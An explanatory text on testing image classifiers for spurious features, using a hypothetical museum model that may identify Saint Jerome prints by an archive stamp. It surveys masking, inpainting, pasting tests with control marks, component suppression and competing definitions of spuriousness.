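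The researchers divided each ImageNet photograph into 196 small patches and blacked out half of them at random. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted its answers towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A picture covered in black squares does look somewhat like a crossword puzzle. The network also changed its answers quickly when the researchers blacked out the patches that seemed least important first, so lost information is unlikely to be the main cause. With a quarter of the picture covered, its new answers were mostly classes largely unrelated to the original ones.

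Covering a highlighted region to test whether the model relies on it can make a bad heatmap look good. Jain and colleagues computed heatmaps with LIME, which hides random combinations of patches and estimates how much each patch contributed. They then covered the highest-scoring patches to see whether the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, predictions changed at about the same rate whether the covered patches came from the network's own heatmap, a different network's heatmap or a random one. Someone who saw the prediction change after covering a highlighted region might therefore have seen the same change after covering a random region.

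The bias is probably smaller when only a stamp is covered, because a stamp might fill one or two of the 196 patches, while the published examples hide 75, scattered across the picture. The museum can check by covering an equally large piece of empty margin on the same print. If that lowers the "Jerome" score as much as covering the stamp does, the drop isn't evidence that the model relies on the stamp.

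Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure of how far random covering shifts a model's answers overall. If $p_c$ is the share of intact pictures that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after covering, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

Suppose the museum's model labels half of the intact prints "Jerome", and 80% of them after random covering. The bias is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$, where 0 would mean no shift in the overall proportions. Individual changes can cancel out. If covering moved 20 prints from "Jerome" to "other saint" and another 20 the opposite way, the bias would be 0. Counting the individual changes as well would reveal them.

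Changing the colour of the patch doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues got similar results with the dataset's average colour and with random colours. Blurring the region reduced the bias but left some of the information in place, and the researchers could still roughly tell the class of a fully blurred photograph. A blurred stamp would still be an oval smudge in the usual corner. If the model still output "Jerome", the museum couldn't tell whether the stamp had no effect on the prediction or the smudge was enough to produce it.

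Vision transformers offer a better option because they can process an incomplete set of patches. One can delete the tokens for the stamp's patches, and the remaining tokens still encode their original positions in the picture. In the same photograph tests, a transformer usually gave the same answer as before or a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm. Deletion is slightly crude because it removes every patch that the stamp touches, including any engraved lines in those patches.

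One can retrain a convolutional network with half of the patches missing, so that covered pictures are no longer unusual inputs. This reduced the bias, but it produces a different model, and the museum wants to know about the one it already has. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust its output scores with a simple linear formula, fitted so that the scores for a covered picture match those for the intact one. This worked well on medical data, including brain scans. The museum would have to fit the formula on randomly placed patches, because a formula fitted on prints with covered stamps would cancel the effect the museum is trying to measure.

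### Filling the hole

Inpainting models fill a hole to match its surroundings instead of leaving a grey square. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) uses them to search for spurious features in photographs. The software captions pictures that the classifier gets right, and a language model lists the objects and the background. An inpainting model, LaMa, then removes one object at a time. If the classifier's answer becomes wrong, the removed object becomes a candidate, and the objects whose removal causes the most wrong answers are treated as spurious. The software tests backgrounds in a similar way, using an image editor that might replace snow with desert.

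ASPIRE can only test what the captions mention, but the museum could use regions from its heatmaps instead. A more serious weakness is that ASPIRE has no control edit, so if a clumsy fill causes the wrong answer, the test still attributes the error to the removed object. Counting results over many pictures reduces the effect of occasional bad fills, but not of a fault that appears in every fill.

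Generators trained on photographs could well have such a fault on prints. The closest evidence is in *Comparison of CoModGANs, LaMa and GLIDE for Art Inpainting* (Cipolina-Kun, Caenazzo and Mazzei, 2022), which describes attempts to complete *Print Gallery*, a lithograph whose centre M. C. Escher left blank. CoModGAN, trained on photographs, reproduced the buildings around a hole convincingly, but the result included graffiti and didn't fit Escher's style or the picture's period. LaMa continued regular patterns well, with some blurring. GLIDE, which also follows a text prompt, often invented uncanny objects. The comparison was small, relied mostly on judgement by eye, and didn't include running a classifier on the results.

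Other studies suggest that the problem is general. *Image Inpainting with External-internal Learning and Monochromic Bottleneck* (2021) reports that models trained on natural photographs usually do much worse on other kinds of picture, such as textures. Reconstructing the structure in a single colour first narrowed the gap, so inpainting might work better on black-and-white engravings than on paintings, although nobody seems to have tested this. *Recursive InPainting (RIP)* (2024) reports that when parts of paintings and photographs were repeatedly refilled, paintings with few details or simple shapes stayed closest to the originals, and straight lines were preserved better than curved ones. The researchers suggest that this is because the models learned mainly from real images. Engraved hatching is full of fine curves, so it could be hard to refill accurately.

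The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. In *I Dream My Painting* (2024), a generator trained on art filled holes in photographs with objects that looked like they came from old paintings.

Newer generators handle drawings better. *HarmonPaint* (2025) presents a method for stylised pictures, which were hard to combine with natural ones using earlier methods, and *OSOR* (2026) includes a benchmark for removing objects from anime images. But some faults aren't specific to art. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026) describes generators that insert unwanted objects and shift colours, and *Towards Seamless Borders* (2025) describes visible boundaries around the filled area. *OSOR* also notes that general-purpose inpainting is sensitive to the outline it is given when an object's effects extend beyond that outline. For a stamp, those effects might include ink that has spread into the paper.

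No published study appears to have measured how often these faults change a classifier's answer on artworks. A patch of photographic texture might change the answer even if the classifier had ignored the stamp. An invented mark in the same corner might hide the classifier's reliance on the stamp by preserving the answer. The museum could estimate how often the first error occurs by filling an equally large area that never had a stamp. If the stamp lies on blank margin, the museum may not need a generator, because it can copy clean paper from elsewhere on the sheet.

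### Removing a concept by instruction

An image-to-image model can edit a picture from a written instruction, without an outline of the object. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-Image-1 to remove concepts from ImageNet photographs while changing as little else as possible. They tested 41 concepts, each paired with a relevant class. For the class "golf ball", for example, they removed grass, plastic and roundness.

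To find out how these edits affected explanations, they computed a concept activation vector for each concept from example pictures and scored the concept's importance to the class before and after the edit. They did this for four convolutional networks, once with real example pictures and once with generated ones.

When the concept was built from real examples, removing it lowered its importance score by 0.031 on average (standard deviation 0.065). With generated examples, the average fall was only 0.013 to 0.016, depending on the generator. Most changes were close to zero, which could mean that the concept was unimportant or that the editor hadn't fully removed it. If the museum built a stamp concept from generated stamps, it might underestimate the effect of removing the real stamp.

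The researchers also found that the fall in importance, measured with real examples, tended to accompany a fall in the network's probability for the class, with a rank correlation of 0.656. They consider this evidence that the removal worked. It is some evidence, but both numbers come from the same edited pictures, so an edit that spoiled the rest of the photograph could lower both. They don't report a control in which the editor removed something irrelevant.

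The choice of concepts also limits what the results can show about spurious features. Roundness is part of what makes something a golf ball, so removing it would be expected to cause a large drop even in a good model. This test is only possible after someone has recognised what the heatmap highlights, because the instruction has to name the concept.

### Pasting the stamp onto other saints

The reverse test is to paste the stamp onto prints that lack it and check whether the model becomes more likely to label them "Jerome". Suppose the model labels 6 of 100 unstamped prints of other saints "Jerome". If the museum pastes the archive stamp onto all 100, the model labels 58 of them "Jerome". If the museum instead pastes a different mark of the same size in the same place, the model labels 15 of them "Jerome".

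$$(58 - 6) - (15 - 6) = 52 - 9 = 43$$

The museum can attribute 43 percentage points to this stamp. Without the control, it would have attributed all 52. The other mark has no connection with Jerome, so its 9 points presumably come from pasting any mark there, which hides some of the print, adds dark edges and makes the sheet look unfamiliar.

With 100 prints, chance could account for some of the difference but not most of it. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 31 to 55 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, but a print-by-print comparison would be more appropriate because both marks went onto the same prints. If the six prints already labelled "Jerome" kept that label, Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score would be 52 out of 94, or 0.55, between their cutoffs for normal and spurious models.

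The control mark should match the stamp's darkness, line thickness and position as well as its size. If it were much paler, the 43 points might only reflect the model's response to dark ink. Several control marks would be better than one, because a single mark could happen to resemble something the model associates with another saint. The museum could also paste the stamp's outline without its lettering, or the whole stamp in another colour, to help identify which property the model uses.

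The pasted area should contain only ink. If the museum copied a rectangle from one of the archive's sheets, it would also copy the archive's paper, and the model might be using the paper. One way to avoid this is to set the paper in the copied rectangle to a brightness of 1, then multiply the rectangle's brightness by the new sheet's. Where the ink is 0.3 and the sheet is 0.9, the result is 0.27, and where there is no ink, the sheet keeps its own tone.

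A real stamp taken from scanned prints should look fairly natural on another scanned print, but other features could be harder to insert. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Reference-based Painterly Inpainting via Diffusion*, developed a method for putting photorealistic objects into paintings because earlier methods weren't designed for such a large difference in style. If the museum pasted a photographed lion into an engraving, it would test the model's response to the clash of styles as well as to the lion.

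### Why removing the stamp is a separate test

The 43 points show that the stamp can make the model more likely to answer "Jerome" for other saints, but not that the model needs the stamp to recognise Jerome himself, because Jerome prints also contain other evidence. Four imaginary models that follow simple rules illustrate the difference, using a Jerome with a lion and another saint without one.

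| The model answers "Jerome" if it detects | Stamp pasted onto another saint | Stamp removed from a Jerome |
|---|---|---|
| A stamp | Changes to "Jerome" | Changes to "other saint" |
| A stamp or a lion | Changes to "Jerome" | Stays "Jerome" |
| A stamp and a lion | Stays "other saint" | Changes to "other saint" |
| A lion | Stays "other saint" | Stays "Jerome" |

The second model would pass a removal test even though it mislabels every stamped print of another saint, and the third would pass a pasting test even though it misses every unstamped print of Jerome. The researchers in the horse case ran both tests.

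The removal test needs its own control, such as erasing an equally large piece of the margin from the same Jerome prints. The test should record the model's scores as well as its labels. If removing the stamp lowers the probability of "Jerome" from 0.99 to 0.70, the label stays the same, but the model was using the stamp and might fail on a print where the lion is hard to see.

### Suppressing a component inside the model

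Suppressing a concept in the activations avoids editing the picture, so no grey square or badly drawn fill can distort the model's output. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of this method that shows exactly how much each component contributes to a class score.

Their method, neural PCA, works on the activations just before the final scores. For class $c$, it multiplies each activation by its weight for that class. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations and $w_c$ the list of weights, the result is

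$$\psi_c(x) = w_c \odot \phi(x),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. Adding up the entries gives the class score, apart from a constant. The method then applies principal component analysis to the training pictures of one class. This finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each one. If some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder and others don't, one direction may correspond to the feeder. The contribution of component $l$ to the score is

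$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi_c(x) - \bar\psi_c,\, v_l\rangle.$$

The first factor is the sum of the direction's entries, and the second measures how far the picture is from the class average $\bar\psi_c$ along that direction. The contributions add up to the class score, again apart from a constant.

Suppose the model has two activations, and a Jerome print exceeds the class average by (3, 1) after weighting. Along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the contributions are 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. Their sum is 4, the same as 3 + 1.

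To suppress a set $S$ of spurious components, the researchers subtract their positive contributions:

$$f_c^{\text{new}}(x) = f_c(x) - \sum_{l \in S}\max\{\alpha_l(x), 0\}$$

Suppressing the first component above lowers the score by 4.2 whatever the component represents, because the drop follows from the arithmetic. Suppression can show how much the output depends on a component, but showing that the component represents the stamp requires other evidence.

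To get that evidence, the museum could paste the stamp onto the 100 prints again while suppressing the component. If the number labelled "Jerome" fell from 58 to about 15, the level seen with the control mark, the component would probably account for most of the stamp's specific effect. If it stayed near 58, the stamp must be affecting the score in another way. As a control, the museum could also suppress other components of similar size, much as Vitry and colleagues removed randomly chosen concepts.

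Suppression in an earlier layer also risks giving the later layers a combination of activations that no picture would produce. This is similar to missingness bias, but inside the model. Neuhaus and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the final sum.

### Pictures with the feature but not the class

The last test uses existing pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds and checked whether classifiers still labeled them "hummingbird". They call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a classifier predict the class by itself.

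They preferred this to masking because covering the exact outline of a bird leaves its shape visible, and covering a whole box around it can hide much of the scene. Accurate outlines also take a lot of work to draw, and the Salient ImageNet project's test, which adds noise to chosen regions, depends on having the right region too. Real photographs, unlike masked ones, have no editing marks.

To find the features, the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, misleading changes to its input, because optimising a picture for such a model tends to produce recognisable shapes. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to maximise $\alpha_l$. A person then looked at the result, the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$ and a Grad-CAM heatmap for each picture. The person marked the component as spurious if an object outside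 the class dominated the generated picture, appeared consistently in the photographs and received most of the highlighting.

The search needed no word list. Checking ten components for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

The software then ranked the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another collection, by $\alpha_l$. For each of 100 features, the researchers selected 75 photographs that contained the feature but not the class object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, includes photographs of graffiti that models label "freight car" and eucalyptus that they label "koala". It also includes photographs of bees on a bird feeder, which the models label "hummingbird" even though "bee" is an available class.

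The researchers measured a model's reliance on the features with AUROC. For "hummingbird", this is how well the model's probability for that class separates real hummingbird photographs from photographs that show the feature but no hummingbird. The table shows the average over the 100 classes. A model that ignored the features should score close to 1.

| Model | Training | Average AUROC | Average AUROC after suppression |
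|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The researchers found the features in one of these models, which are now several years old, but the features affected all the others too. This suggests that the problem comes largely from the training photographs. Models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which some of the features are classes of their own, usually did better. Suppressing the features helped every model in the table, most of all the one in which they were found. That model's ordinary accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%, and some of the answers it lost had been right only because of a spurious feature.

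The researchers deliberately collected failures by keeping a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had assigned it to the class. The scores therefore don't measure how often a bird feeder alone produces the answer "hummingbird". The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four classifiers and also ranked the photographs, which probably makes its score worse than it would be on a random sample.

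The photographs also show things other than the suspected feature. A photograph of a bird feeder usually includes a garden, and many of the pictures the search returned for the hummingbird component showed red flowers instead of feeders. The model may therefore give a wrong answer because of something near the suspected feature. Pasting isolates a single feature better, though real pictures are more useful for showing that the problem can occur without any editing.

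The museum could test its model on maps or landscapes from the same archive that carry the stamp but show no saint. The model has only two possible answers, so it might label half of these sheets "Jerome" even if it ignored the stamp. The museum would therefore need to compare the results with those for unstamped maps and landscapes. It would be better to take these from the same archive, because sheets from another library would also differ in paper and scanner.

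## Deciding whether a feature the model relies on is spurious

Suppose the pasting test has convinced the museum that its model relies on the archive stamp. The museum still has to explain why that is a problem. It can't do so from the size of the effect, because it would welcome the same effect from a pasted lion.

### Three standards

Researchers use at least three standards for calling a feature spurious, often without saying which one they have in mind.

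Under the object standard, a feature is spurious if it lies outside the object that the class names. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to appear with the object but are not part of it, like the fingers in photographs of a "band aid". Anyone who can outline the object can apply this standard, but outlines can be wrong. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) checks what a model uses against boxes around the objects in ImageNet photographs. It lists faulty boxes, including some that miss the object or cover only part of it, among the reasons for high spuriousness scores.

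A feature is spurious by the causal standard if it has no causal or definitional link to the class. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) gives the statistical version, in which two things appear related only by coincidence or because something else affects both. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a stricter version for concept vectors, where a feature is spurious if it predicts a concept but isn't causally necessary for it. Requiring necessity seems too strict for a saint's attributes, since it would make Jerome's lion spurious just because he can be depicted without it.

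By the conditions-of-use standard, a feature is spurious if its link to the class breaks where people use the model. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) states this formally. For a class $y$, it divides the picture into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$ such that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

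The stamp is spurious because it appears on 80% of the Jeromes in the museum's training data but on none in a library that doesn't stamp its images. Read strictly, the definition would also make the lion spurious if it appeared in 60% of the museum's Jeromes and 50% of the library's. A more practical definition would count a feature as spurious only if the change is large enough to make the model noticeably worse.

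Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang surveyed, 44% defined spuriousness by whether a feature generalises to new data, 36% by whether it is relevant to the task, and only 4% by causation. In image research, a feature often counts as relevant if it is part of the foreground object. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user expects and is rarely a property of the data itself. If so, two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a feature is spurious without either misreading the evidence.

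### Where the standards disagree

The cube's grey colour in the CLEVR-Hans renderings meets the object standard because it is on the cube. It fails the other two standards because the class doesn't require grey and the cubes in the test images had other colours.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes a photograph in which most of a burning matchstick lies outside the frame. The classifier still recognised the matchstick, apparently by its flame. It's hard to decide whether the flame is a spurious feature, because it isn't part of a matchstick but matches do cause flames.

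Whether a feature is spurious depends as much on the class as on the feature. Singla and colleagues also found a neuron that seemed to respond to mountains. Workers judged this feature spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but core for the mountain, valley and volcano classes.

Bell and Wang give an example of a link that isn't causal but still holds. The tidal range and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, yet a model could predict the tidal range fairly well from the brightness.

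| Feature and class | Object standard | Causal standard | Conditions-of-use standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, for scenes with a large cube | Legitimate | Spurious | Spurious if cubes vary in colour |
| Flame, for "matchstick" | Spurious | Legitimate | Spurious among pictures of candles |
| Mountain, for "alpine ibex" | Spurious | Arguable, since the animal lives there | Spurious in zoo photographs |
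| Brightness of the night, for the tide | Does not apply | Spurious | Legitimate while the link holds |

The object standard also depends on which labels are available. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a class for the tench but none for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant.

The main difficulty with the conditions-of-use standard is that researchers rarely specify the conditions. No correlation holds in every conceivable collection, so a museum that required this would have to reject both the lion and the stamp as spurious. Bell and Wang cite a proposal to have parties with different interests, including developers and users, define the tests. A curator and the model's developer could each list the collections on which they expect the model to work.

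The conditions-of-use standard seems most useful for the museum, which can gather prints from those collections and measure what happens. Before such prints are available, causal reasoning helps predict which links will break. The object standard is mainly a quick way to sort many candidates.

### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi applied the object standard to photographs on a large scale. Their candidate features were the neurons in the second-to-last layer of a robust ResNet-50, the kind of model used to create Spurious ImageNet. For each class, they kept the five neurons that contributed most to the class score, measuring contribution as a neuron's average activation multiplied by its weight for the class. They didn't select neurons by their connection with mistakes, because a model can rely on a spurious feature and still classify every picture correctly.

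Five paid online workers judged each neuron. They saw the five pictures that activated it most strongly, a heatmap for each, and altered copies that exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. They also saw the class's name and definition, and three ordinary photographs of the class. Each worker decided whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as spurious if a majority chose "separate object" or "background".

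The study covered 1,160 features, five from each of 232 classes. Workers judged 160 of them spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", workers judged all five features spurious.

A verdict based on five pictures might not hold for others, so the researchers added a validation step. For each spurious feature, they collected the 65 photographs of the class that activated the neuron most. Workers then compared the heatmaps for the top five and bottom five of these photographs. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers thought both sets highlighted the same thing. This is good evidence that the neurons had consistent meanings, but the validation step didn't test whether the features were actually spurious.

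To find out whether an ordinary ResNet-50 used these regions, the researchers added random noise $z$ to each picture $x$ in proportion to the heatmap $m$:

$$x' = x + \sigma(z \odot m)$$

They chose noise instead of black patches to limit missingness bias. At the strength they used, $\sigma = 0.25$, the content of the pictures was still recognisable.

| Class | Region judged spurious | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
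|---|---|---|
| Space bar | Keys | 46.2 |
| Band aid | Fingers | 41.5 |
| Plate | Food | 32.3 |
| Butterfly | Flowers | 21.5 |
| Potter's wheel | Vase | 21.5 |

Each figure comes from the 65 photographs in which the feature was strongest, so the loss for "band aid" is 27 of those photographs and doesn't describe the whole class. The object standard can also be odd. The keys are separate from the space bar, but a space bar is by definition part of a keyboard.

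The most striking result was for "drake", where noise on the regions judged spurious, which included the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points. Noise on core regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

In 2022, Singla and colleagues extended the project to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and workers judged 630 of 5,000 features spurious. The researchers also made the validation stricter by showing 15 heatmaps for each feature. Core features passed validation 96.5% of the time and spurious ones 86.8%, so the heatmaps were less consistent for spurious features, which matter most to someone looking for faults.

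A later study found two problems with the 2021 study's noise test. The test used different sets of photographs for core and spurious regions, and a heatmap for the background could also cover much of the object. In the revised test, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 7.8 points when noise covered everything outside the object and 34.6 points when it covered the object. The 2021 study had found similar losses in both cases for four standard models. The later result is more reassuring, but it averages over many classes with no known spurious feature, so the model could still rely heavily on water to recognise a drake.

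A feature that fails the object standard isn't always harmful. Singla and colleagues compared the robust model's correct and incorrect predictions for each class. In 84 classes, spurious features were stronger and core features weaker when the model was wrong, which suggests that the spurious features caused mistakes. In 17 classes, they found the reverse, and the spurious features seemed to prevent mistakes, as the flame did for the matchstick.

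### What a majority vote can settle

Using five workers instead of one reduces careless errors. If each has an 80% chance of being right and they answer independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if the question requires knowledge that most of them lack, and each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right 32% of the time. Adding more such workers would lower that figure further.

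Non-specialists can judge whether a highlighted region is on a familiar object. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, all five workers recognised a barn spider's legs as part of the spider. There is little reason to trust a similar vote on whether an ointment jar identifies Mary Magdalene, or whether a correlation will hold in another library.

The wording of the question put to workers can also decide the result. In early trials, Singla and Feizi described a spurious feature as one that could be absent without changing the label, which is close to the strict test of causal necessity. Workers then judged a dog's limbs spurious, because people can recognise a dog without seeing its limbs. Singla and Feizi changed the question to whether the feature was part of the object, which makes the limbs core.

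### The stamp, the Christ Child and the paper

The stamp fails all three standards. It isn't part of Jerome, it is there because of who owned the print, and it wouldn't reliably identify him when the model is used on other prints. Prints of Jerome from a library that stamps nothing would have no stamp. Among the archive's remaining sheets, nearly every saint would have one, so it would no longer distinguish Jerome.

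The Christ Child is harder to judge. The ArtDL classifier's map for the Virgin Mary also covered him, and Milani and Fraternali took this to mean that the model had learned useful context. He fails the object standard because he is a separate figure. Jerome's lion and Mary Magdalene's jar fail it for the same reason, so the object standard is a poor choice for iconography. By the causal standard, the Child is legitimate because Mary's role as his mother is central to how painters represent her.

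The answer is less certain under the conditions-of-use standard, because painters also often showed Saint Anthony of Padua holding the Child. ArtDL has 19,365 images labelled with Mary and only 214 labelled with Anthony, so a model trained on it would lose little accuracy by treating every Child as a sign of Mary. In a collection from Franciscan churches, where Anthony is likely to be more common, this could cause many mistakes. The Child seems to be legitimate supporting evidence for Mary, but not sufficient by himself. The museum could check whether the model treats him as sufficient by running it on pictures of Anthony with the Child but without Mary.

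This verdict is provisional because the heatmap is the only evidence that the model uses the Child. Milani and Fraternali note that the two figures are usually close together and sometimes overlap, so a coarse heatmap centred on Mary could cover the Child even if the model did not use him.

Whether paper tone is spurious depends on the task. The object standard can't settle the question, because the tone covers the whole sheet. If the task is to identify the saint, the tone fails the other two standards, because depicting Jerome doesn't make paper yellow and the correlation is unlikely to hold for sheets that have a different history or were scanned on a different machine.

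If the task is to date a print, the paper's tone has a causal link to the answer, since paper tends to yellow with age and papermakers changed their materials over time. But the tone is evidence for the date of the sheet, and a printer could have used a plate engraved a century earlier. Storage and scanning also affect the colour. To check for an effect of scanning, the museum could scan some sheets again on a second machine. If the model dated the same sheet to 1620 from the first scan and 1710 from the second, it would be responding at least partly to the scanner.

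### Agreeing on what the region shows

These verdicts depend on everyone knowing what the feature is. When the feature has no name, reviewers see only a highlighted region and may be judging different things. Suppose five people look at a highlighted corner of a print. Two see a stamp, two see a water stain, and one sees the plate mark, the dent that the edge of a copper plate leaves in the paper. All five might call the feature spurious for recognising Jerome, but the museum wouldn't know which of the three to remove.

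Published evidence suggests that people often, but not always, agree on what a heatmap shows. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) asked five people to sort heatmaps for photographs of 12 bird species into groups and name the groups however they liked. Participants could leave out any map that confused them. The researchers found significant agreement, although each person used a different set of concepts. Agreement is easier with birds because most people know what a beak or a wing looks like. Non-specialists would probably agree less about marks on old paper.

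In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people each wrote a sentence describing the highlighted regions for each neuron. They agreed more for some networks than for others. The published descriptions include "metal hooks" and "rusty objects", which could both fit the same pictures, although one describes a shape and the other a material. Reviewers of the stamp could also disagree about whether the feature is its outline or its colour.

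People can still disagree about which part of an image matches the target, even when the target is named. In the ranking study from *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*, viewers looking for a "girdle" in a painting of a goldsmith's shop marked the woman's belt far more often than the red wedding girdle hanging over the ledge.

Additional pictures can help if reviewers use them. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the exaggerated picture showed that the neuron responded to the wires. But in their written reasons, the workers used "highlighted", referring to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", referring to the exaggerated pictures, only 29 times. Their instructions were to use the exaggerated pictures when a heatmap was unclear, so many may have thought the heatmaps were clear enough.

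The museum could ask reviewers to write down what they see before they discuss it or learn which class the map is for. At least one of them should know how prints are made. If the descriptions differ, the museum can test each one separately, for example by adding only the stamp to some prints and only the stain to others. The reviewers should agree on what the feature is before they vote on whether it is spurious.

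### A record of the finding

A verdict of "spurious" is hard to check later if nobody recorded the task or the standard used. The table gives two example records, one for the museum's stamp and one for a model that identifies Mary in paintings. The reviewer entries are invented.

| | Archive stamp | Christ Child |
|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions of use | Identify Jerome in prints from other libraries | Identify Mary in paintings from many collections |
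| Feature | Oval ink stamp near the margin; reviewers described it separately and agreed | Child in Mary's arms or beside her |
| Test of influence | Pasted onto 100 prints of other saints; effect 43 points larger than a control mark's | None yet, only activation maps; next step is to remove the Child and, as a control, another figure |
| Standard applied | Conditions of use | Causal or definitional link |
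| Who judged | Print curator and model developer | Two art historians |
| Verdict | Spurious | Legitimate as supporting evidence, if the model uses it |
| What would reverse the verdict | The task changes to identifying which archive owned a print | The model labels pictures of Anthony with the Child "Mary" |
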